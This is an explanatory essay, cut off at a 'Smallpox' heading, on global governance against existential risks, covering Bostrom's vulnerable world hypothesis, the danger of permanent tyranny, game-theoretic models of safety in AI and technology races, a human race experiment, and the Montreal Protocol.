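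Thorstad has more respect for an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they value another car or holiday less and staying alive more, so a sensible society moves workers into safety work until risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that most of the risk comes from new technology, not consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. The model also assumes that society spends optimally, but separate states do not spend optimally on a global public good such as safety. A world system might correct this last problem, so the economic argument may depend on a political one.

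### Whether it would come in time, and last

If the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity has a 69% chance of surviving two centuries but only a 40% chance of surviving five. Apart from Wendt's guess, the theories don't predict when global governance would emerge, so Jebari and Adler extrapolate from the last fifty years. World trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022, and new institutions appeared, including the Helsinki Accords (1975), the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (in force since 1994) and the International Criminal Court (2002).

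This is thin evidence for a forecast that covers centuries. The newest of their institutions is more than twenty years old, and the most powerful states have not joined the Court. Trade can grow for decades between countries that are preparing to fight each other. Masrouri, Tilder and Yang (2026), introducing an issue of the *Journal of World-Systems Research*, describe intensifying geopolitical rivalry, democratic backsliding and challenges to existing forms of global governance. Their editorial does not measure these trends, and a few bad years would not refute a long trend, but liberals expect improvement in exactly these areas. On ecological collapse, the Global Challenges Foundation (2025) argues that the world already has the knowledge and policies it needs but lacks the collective will to act in time.

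A world system would also have to last. Wendt thinks that only a world state is stable, Fukuyama thinks the same of liberal democracy, and the political theorist Daniel Deudney thinks that mutual control of weapons would be stable as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor. None of them can cite a precedent. At an extinction risk of 0.1% per century, the average survival time is about 100,000 years, and no government has lasted more than a small fraction of that.

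Suppose a world system starts next century, holds the risk at 0.1% for a thousand years and then collapses, and the risk returns to one in six. Removing this century's risk would then add about 2.6 centuries, compared with 167 if the safety were permanent. A temporary system could still be decisive if people used the time to make themselves safe in some other way, for example by developing defences that no later government would need to maintain by treaty, but lasting safety would then depend mostly on those other measures. Jebari and Adler hint at this when they say that such a system would give humanity ample opportunity to pursue other strategies.

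### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a different reason for wanting strong global governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

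Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and states cannot reliably cooperate with each other when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

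By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than extinction. He divides the vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Imagined example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution before first use |
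| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from common materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from doing enormous damage | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance and ordinary regulation |

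Bostrom finds gentler remedies inadequate. Halting all technological development would be almost impossible, and he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives does little against a Type-1 danger. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 of them. He thinks halving that number would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether destroying civilisation would take one such person or many thousands.

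For Type 1, he describes an extreme remedy, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious activity, and officers check what it flags and can send the police. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. A single country that refused to take part could endanger everyone, so global governance would have to make every country comply. Domestic surveillance would not reduce the incentives in Type 2a and might worsen them, since states with tight control over their citizens have fought the bloodiest wars.

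Bostrom thinks it might be too late to start building anything like this once a black ball has appeared. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days. Treaties are slow as well. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet after decades of effort they had managed only limited disarmament.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The more probable it is, the more it supports stronger policing and governance, but he leaves open whether that support outweighs the reasons against, and he does not conclude that the world should build the panopticon. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. The dispute is hard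 to settle because nobody can check in advance what future inventions will make possible. Defences improve along with weapons, and a later invention may remove a danger that an earlier one created.

Type 0 and Type 1 are both problems for Jebari and Adler. By definition, perfect cooperation does not prevent Type 0. Type 1 is a problem because individuals could still be armed even if states were at peace. To disarm them, the world system would need much stronger powers over ordinary people than Jebari and Adler's definition includes, and those powers are the main reason to fear such a system.

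### Permanent tyranny

Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". It might be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI system, or a set of strong, self-enforcing global norms. A singleton could solve every problem of cooperation between states. It could also prevent any challenge to its own rule, so a bad one might last for ever. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and calls a world government a single point of failure.

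The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that relying on world government to prevent catastrophe may lead to something worse. In a book chapter he quoted on the economics website Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He acknowledged that this estimate involved a lot of guesswork.

His explanation of how such a regime could last is more useful than the number. Totalitarian states tend to weaken when their founders die and less committed successors take over. As Caplan explained at Econlib (2005), a regime with free neighbours cannot shut its future leaders off from the outside world without falling dangerously behind its rivals, and what those leaders see abroad undermines their faith in the system. A worldwide regime would have no rivals to fall behind and no foreign societies for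 its leaders to see. He therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger. The main technological danger, in his view, is anything that solves the problem of succession, such as a treatment that kept a dictator alive indefinitely.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad, and argues that voters would know even less about what their government was doing than they do now. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2017) also considers global governance a problematic solution to existential threats.

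The path to permanent tyranny has several difficult steps. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, describes several of these steps as unlikely. But if a world state already existed, the path would be much shorter, because whoever captured it would have worldwide control and no outside competitors.

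Suppose a world government cuts extinction risk to 0.1% per century but has a 1% chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. The combined risk is then about 1.1% per century, and in Thorstad's model the gain from getting through this century drops from 167 centuries to about 15. Under these assumptions, preventing tyranny matters more than any further reduction in extinction risk.

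The case for a panopticon has a similar weakness. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would be appalling, but civilisation could probably recover from it, whereas it could not recover from a permanent tyranny. If the long-term future matters most, avoiding disasters of that size does not justify even a modest chance of permanent tyranny. The risk is easier to justify if the alternative really is extinction.

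Bostrom replies that refusing to build such a system does not remove the danger. A cautious project started in calm times might prevent a more brutal one started in a panic after the first attacks. He also suggests designs in which several independent bodies must approve before anyone can see the data. This may be the best answer available, but it depends on those bodies staying independent for as long as the system exists.

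### Restraint without a world state

Deudney applies a similar idea to weapons. In Jebari and Adler's account, he accepts that nuclear weapons have made unrestrained sovereignty too dangerous. He would have states reduce their means of destruction, keep the parts separate and slow down their use, rather than give all the weapons to one government. No single authority could launch an attack, because the control systems would require several to agree.

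For example, a state might store its warheads a day's drive from its missiles and let foreign inspectors watch the stores. It could still retaliate after an attack, so deterrence would survive, but a false alarm could not start a war within minutes. This would end high alert and launch on warning, the practices assumed in the earlier estimate of nuclear danger. States would remain separate in most other ways and could still compete in trade, science and ideas. People under a bad government could therefore still see a better one, which is the protection Caplan wants to keep.

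Jebari and Adler count this as a world system of governance. It seems the most attractive version they discuss, because it addresses the most dangerous part of great-power rivalry without creating a power that a tyrant could seize. It is much less complete than a world state, though. Biological weapons and software are harder to monitor than missiles, which are large and countable, because a biological weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory and software can be copied. The system also does little to restrain individuals unless each state agrees to police its own.

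The arrangement also has no world army to enforce it, so it lasts only while the strongest states think they are safer inside it than outside. A government that moves its warheads away from its missiles needs to know that its rival has done the same.

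## What rivals in a race should know about each other

When inspectors confirm that a rival's warheads are in storage, a government can more safely keep its own in storage too. But in a race to develop a new technology, learning about a rival can make everyone less safe. A laboratory that discovers a competitor is only weeks behind may skip final safety tests that it might have run if it had known nothing about the competitor's progress.

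Game theorists study such races by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no rival can gain by changing only their own. Their models give different results on openness, largely because they make different assumptions about what the rivals learn and whether they learn it in time to react.

### One choice and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though the model fits any race with a large prize for finishing first. Each team has a capability $c$, equally likely to be anything from 0 to $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

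Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets $1 - e$ if a rival succeeds, where $e$ is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who wins, while one with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of $\mu$ sets how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. This rarely changes who wins when $\mu$ is 10, but when $\mu$ is 0.1, the most reckless team wins almost regardless of ability.

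Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All of them choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth $s(1-e)$, so the extra chance is worth $\varepsilon s e/\mu$. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the two are equal:

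$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

Now let each team know its own capability $x$ but nobody else's. A stronger team can afford more precautions, and the same balancing of gain against cost gives $s(x) = x/k$, where $k = en - e + 1$, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over the likely capability of the winner gives

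$$P(\text{disaster}) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)k} & \text{if } \mu < k \\[2ex] \dfrac{k^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} & \text{if } \mu \ge k \end{cases}$$

If all capabilities are public, only the gap $\Delta$ between the best two teams matters. The strongest team wins, but it has to skimp enough to keep the second team from trying to beat it. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which would also be its payoff. If it stays behind it gets $(1-e)s$. It therefore stays behind as long as $s$ is no more than $\Delta/e$, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if the gap is larger than $e$. The result is

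$$P(\text{disaster}) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \text{if } \mu < e \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \dfrac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} & \text{if } \mu \ge e \end{cases}$$

For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Importance of ability, $\mu$ | Enmity, $e$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
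| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Lower enmity usually reduces the risk and never raises it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects, agreeing on common aims, and agreeing to take more care than the equilibrium requires. In the top row, with no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both kept to complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5.

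Once each team knows its own capabilities, the effect of revealing them to rivals depends on $\mu$ and the level of enmity. At $\mu = 1$, revealing them makes no difference under full enmity and reduces the risk under half enmity. At $\mu = 3$, it roughly doubles the risk. Under half enmity, revealing capabilities starts to increase the risk when $\mu$ exceeds about 1.7.

When rivals know each other's capabilities, unequal teams avoid needless haste, but closely matched teams rush more. For example, when $\mu$ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if it knows nothing about its rival. If it learns that the rival is at 0.1, it can take every precaution. If the rival turns out to be at 0.8, it cuts its safety level to 0.2.

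When ability matters most (high $\mu$), most teams with private information are strong enough to take full precautions. They cut corners only when they are weak, and the winner is weak only if every team is weak. With two teams, the chance of that falls as $1/\mu^2$. With public information, teams cut corners when they are close in ability, which can happen even if both are strong, and the chance of that falls only as $1/\mu$. Public information is therefore riskier than private information at high $\mu$, although both risks are lower than at low $\mu$.

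Total ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't much use as advice. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to total ignorance, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that can forecast its own progress is no longer in that state, so the practical choice is between private and public information. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which is one way to reduce enmity.

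More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% with no information, and from 67% to 83% with either private or public information. The exception is private information at high $\mu$, where extra teams make it less likely that the winner is weak. At $\mu = 10$ and full enmity, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams, compared with 1.3% with two.

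None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for a real race.

### Races that luck can decide

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop it. They keep two rivals, here states, with the same choice between safety and speed, but let the weaker performer win by luck. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating state $j$ is

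$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}$$

They call $m$ the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when $m$ is 1, and an 88% chance when $m$ is 10. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the earlier one.

Decisiveness matters most for two states that find out they are level. If both choose a safety level $s$ and enmity is 1, a cut of $\varepsilon$ raises a state's chance of winning by $m\varepsilon/4$, which is worth $sm\varepsilon/4$. It costs $\varepsilon/2$ in extra risk, so each state chooses

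$$s = \frac{2}{m}$$

or complete safety if $m$ is 2 or less. At $m = 4$ they take half the possible precautions, and at $m = 20$ only a tenth. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues they would take none. When luck plays a large part, discovering that a rival is close does little harm, because a small sacrifice of safety buys only a small advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less dangerous than private information except in highly decisive races. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a limit on the result of Armstrong and colleagues. The second row of the table shows openness reducing the risk even when the race is as decisive as possible, which further narrows the case for secrecy.

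The race for the atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can give people a reason to hurry. American officials didn't know how far Germany had got. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Edward Teller, who feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The physicists showed that ignition was improbable, but some still worried until after the first test. Better information about Germany would have removed much of the reason to hurry, if people had believed it.

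Decisiveness probably changes as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are searching through a wide range of ideas, and high when the new technology is a version of an existing one. This complicates the design of a policy of openness, because openness would be safest early on, when there is least to reveal, and most dangerous near the end of the race, when rivals most want to know who is ahead.

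In some races, the loser's precautions also affect the risk. A state that loses a race to build a biological weapon may still have a leak from its laboratory. The more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because precautions are then a public good.

Learning that a rival is far behind could reassure some pairs of states but alarm others. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind delays using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that hostility is moderate or the state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this model implied that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries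 in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for certain sizes of gap.

### Races with many rounds

In all the equilibria worked out so far, each competitor chooses its level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers can change course after seeing what their rivals do. Unsafe developers work $q$ times as fast as safe ones but face a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out their gains. Strategies spread as developers imitate whoever does well.

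When the final prize is much larger than anything a developer earns along the way, two thresholds follow from simple arithmetic. Two safe developers share the prize at the normal speed. Two unsafe ones share it $q$ times as fast and keep it with probability $1-p$, so safety is better for both when $(1-p)q < 1$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{q}$$

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a safe developer gets half the prize half the time, while an unsafe one averages three quarters of it, multiplied by $(1-p)q$. Safety spreads only if

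$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3q}$$

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would be better off working safely, but imitation leads them to work unsafely. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for the group, although this counts only the developers' gains and losses, not those of bystanders.

Han and colleagues include a developer who starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Such reciprocity protects cooperation in many repeated games. Here it doesn't move the thresholds when the prize is close, because the unsafe rival gets a head start and wins before a response can make much difference. It does better when the prize is remote and the gains in each round matter more.

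### Pacing as an equilibrium

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race with no finish line. Two firms can each develop at any speed from zero to one and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed $g$ between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face the same yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because systems already above the threshold stay risky until the threshold catches up.

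Pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match, which is $g$ in this model. Dario Amodei called for something like this across the AI industry in September 2026, and Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-maximising firms would do it voluntarily.

A firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. Let $r$ be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the value of each path, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is

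$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

This inequality compares two payoffs. To find out what the firms will do, one has to ask whether either would gain by departing from the plan, and that gives three regions:

- With a hazard below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races from a level start can secure at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, because the rival cannot get ahead of it. No promise to pace for less than that would hold.
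- With a hazard from $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- With a hazard above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

The payoff test happens to mark where pacing becomes possible, but passing it doesn't guarantee pacing. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows alone loses growth at rate $\alpha$ and gains nothing, but when both firms slow, each also suffers less from the other's progress.

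As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 50% a year, $\beta$ 30%, $r$ 30% and $g$ one half. The limits on the hazard are then 10% and 25% a year. At a hazard of 15%, pacing is worth five years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth four, but the firms could end up doing either.

In a similar case with different values, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms starting level would earn 16% more by pacing together than by racing together. A firm with a small lead that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. In this middle region the firms have something close to a coordination problem, since each would pace if it expected the other to. A public commitment might be enough to solve this problem, as long as each firm can see whether the other keeps its commitment.

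The lowest region is more worrying. With the invented numbers, a hazard of 9% a year is too low to sustain pacing, although two firms racing at that hazard would more likely than not cause a disaster within eight years. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society. A risk that is low in this model could be intolerable to everyone else, so self-interested pacing is no substitute for making firms bear more of the cost.

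Faster safety research helps, perhaps more than expected. If $g$ rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the limits would fall to 4% and 10%, because the firms would give up less growth by keeping to the safe speed. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

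Pacing also needs to start before the firms are far above the threshold. In the example with a 15% hazard, the longest joint pause that benefits both firms is about a year. If safety took longer than that to catch up, both would do better to keep racing. Under the pacing strategy, the laggard races until it catches up with the leader, which may have to pause in the meantime. Real firms might find this hard to accept, and even in the model, a leader whose frontier is far above the threshold would refuse.

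Raising $\beta$ makes firms more hostile in a sense, since each loses more from the other's progress, but it also makes pacing easier to sustain. The more the firms' advances cancel out, the less they gain by racing together. At a $\beta$ of 40%, the lower limit in the example falls from 10% to 5%. In a race for a single prize, by contrast, a team that hates losing takes more risk to win.

The firms may also cooperate in unsafe ways. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is constant in the middle region and the firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. An agreement that fully satisfied the firms could still endanger everyone else.

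### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. AI companies often use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay $L$ between building a model and deploying it. Profits and risk come only from deployed models, and a rival sees nothing until deployment.

A firm that secretly races gains a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it cannot recover the lost ground, and the cheat earns higher profits until a disaster happens. The longer the delay, the better cheating looks. With the same invented numbers, the longest delay at which pacing survives is:

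| Hazard above the threshold | Can pacing hold if progress is visible? | Longest delay at which it still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | No | None |
| 11% | Yes | About 4 months |
| 15% | Yes | About 22 months |
| 20% | Yes | About 4.6 years |
| 30% | Yes | Any delay |

Openness therefore matters most where pacing pays only slightly better than racing. At 30%, a firm would pace even if it could see nothing, while at 9% even a perfect view of its rival wouldn't lead it to pace. Shortening the delay makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it, because both firms could still race at any delay.

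Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by hosting evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. This would shorten the delay between making progress and revealing it, without making the firms deploy anything sooner.

This assumes that the evaluators can measure AI capabilities accurately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Rivals may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. An underestimate could hide cheating, and an overestimate could start the race that the inspections were meant to prevent. Firms would also have to agree on the safety threshold, which the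 model treats as known.

### Ability and conduct

Openness looks dangerous in some rows of the first table and valuable in the contest between two firms because the rivals learn different things. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn each other's ability, which has already been set by chance. Each team then chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot reward a careful rival or punish a careless one. It can only use the information to work out how much risk it needs to take to win.

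In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can observe each other's conduct. The firms that agree to pace themselves start level, and each needs to know whether the other has sped up since. A firm that sees cheating can respond, and the expectation of that response makes cheating less attractive. The information helps mainly by making a race unnecessary, even if no firm ever discovers a violation.

The contrast would weaken if a real contest had an end, for example if the first firm to reach some capability could shut its rival out for good. Near that point, a firm that cheated would no longer fear the consequences, and its decision would be much like the single choice that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Fudenberg and Koh's result depends heavily on the long future in their model, so people who expect AI to give one firm or country a decisive advantage have reason to doubt that pacing would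 hold until the end.

Rivals might be able to show how they are behaving without revealing much about their abilities. An inspector could certify that a laboratory had kept to an agreed speed limit, as a nuclear inspector certifies that warheads are in storage, without publishing how close it was to a breakthrough. Its rivals would learn what they need to keep holding back, and less of what would tempt them to speed up. Sharing technical findings is a separate question, because it changes what a rival can do. None of the models includes such a certificate, and it would be hard to design for AI because evidence that a firm had kept to the limit would largely reveal how capable its systems are.

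### How people play a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies people in a race, rather than the competitors in models, who are assumed to calculate well. The study recruited 471 participants online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played as a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

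The company with the most steps won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe moves also built up a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. This risk was the share of moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it never harmed the rival.

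Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A participant's taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how that person played.

The payoffs help explain the weak response to risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would tie and get 59 units each. If one of them made a single Unsafe move, that player would win by half a step with a setback risk of only 10%, and could expect about 99 units. A single Unsafe move like this greatly raised a player's expected earnings at every level of risk. When the maximum risk was 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more (61 units each)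 than two who always chose Safe, so choosing Unsafe wasn't obviously a mistake there.

The difference between 64% and 56% should also be read with caution. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69% of that group but 23% of the 60% group. When the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

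The rival's previous move was a better predictor. The odds that a participant played Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. Someone with an even chance of playing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. This result was exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading it as cause and effect, because each choice also reflects everything that happened before it. In their pre-planned analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, the odds for participants who had just played Safe were only about a third higher after an opponent's Unsafe move, and the difference just missed statistical significance.

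The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round move. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimates go in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate these cases, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fear of falling behind may well drive real races, but this experiment offers only modest support for the idea.

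The copying is more relevant to pacing. Answering a rival's lapse with a lapse, and restraint with restraint, is roughly what makes a threat to resume racing believable. It also means one early mistake could set off a series of others. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduce the broad pattern with a model in which some players start Safe and others start Unsafe, and all then copy their opponent. At the highest risk the Safe starters do best, while at 60% risk starting Unsafe works better.

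All the participants could see their opponent's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, and they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Visibility alone didn't produce restraint under these payoffs. The experiment can't show whether it helped at all, because no group played without it. A better test of the models would hide the rival's moves from half of the pairs and make a disaster harm both players.

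## The record of cooperation against large risks

Governments have made agreements about the ozone layer, smallpox, nuclear weapons and germ warfare, and people who think cooperation can protect civilisation usually cite at least one of them. To judge each case, we need to know what the parties shared, what held them to the agreement, and what would probably have happened without it. The last is the hardest to establish because it can't be observed, and advocates tend to skip it.

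### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were causing the loss.

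The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it several times as the evidence improved, and the treaty has eliminated over 99% of the controlled substances, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025).

Protecting the ozone layer, like cutting carbon emissions, depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, so free riding should have been a serious problem. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules largely solved it. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so each country that joined made staying out more expensive for the rest. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch. Agreement was also easier because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, began to support international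 limits in 1986, probably in part because it expected to sell the replacements.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is fairly easy to detect because CFCs show up in air samples. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). A year later it was the largest in a decade, which The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals is a better measure. Over Antarctica, it has fallen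 about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment was due in 2026.

Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 ozone hole, which reached 10.5 million square miles, would have been one to two million square miles (roughly 10% to 20%) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak. But without a treaty, the chemicals would probably have kept increasing. In 2009, Newman and other scientists simulated a world in which CFC production grew by 3% a year, and two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

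The simulation probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved, because governments were unlikely to let skin cancer rates soar for decades without acting. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the new controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of some $1.4 trillion, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had good reason to adopt the controls without a treaty. The treaty's main achievement was probably to bring in countries that had weaker reasons to act, and to bring them in earlier than they would have acted alone.

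Many ozone-depleting gases also warm the climate, so restricting them limits warming, a benefit that few people had in mind in 1987. Some of their replacements warm the climate too. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports the assessment's estimate that a 2016 amendment restricting those replacements would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Smallpox

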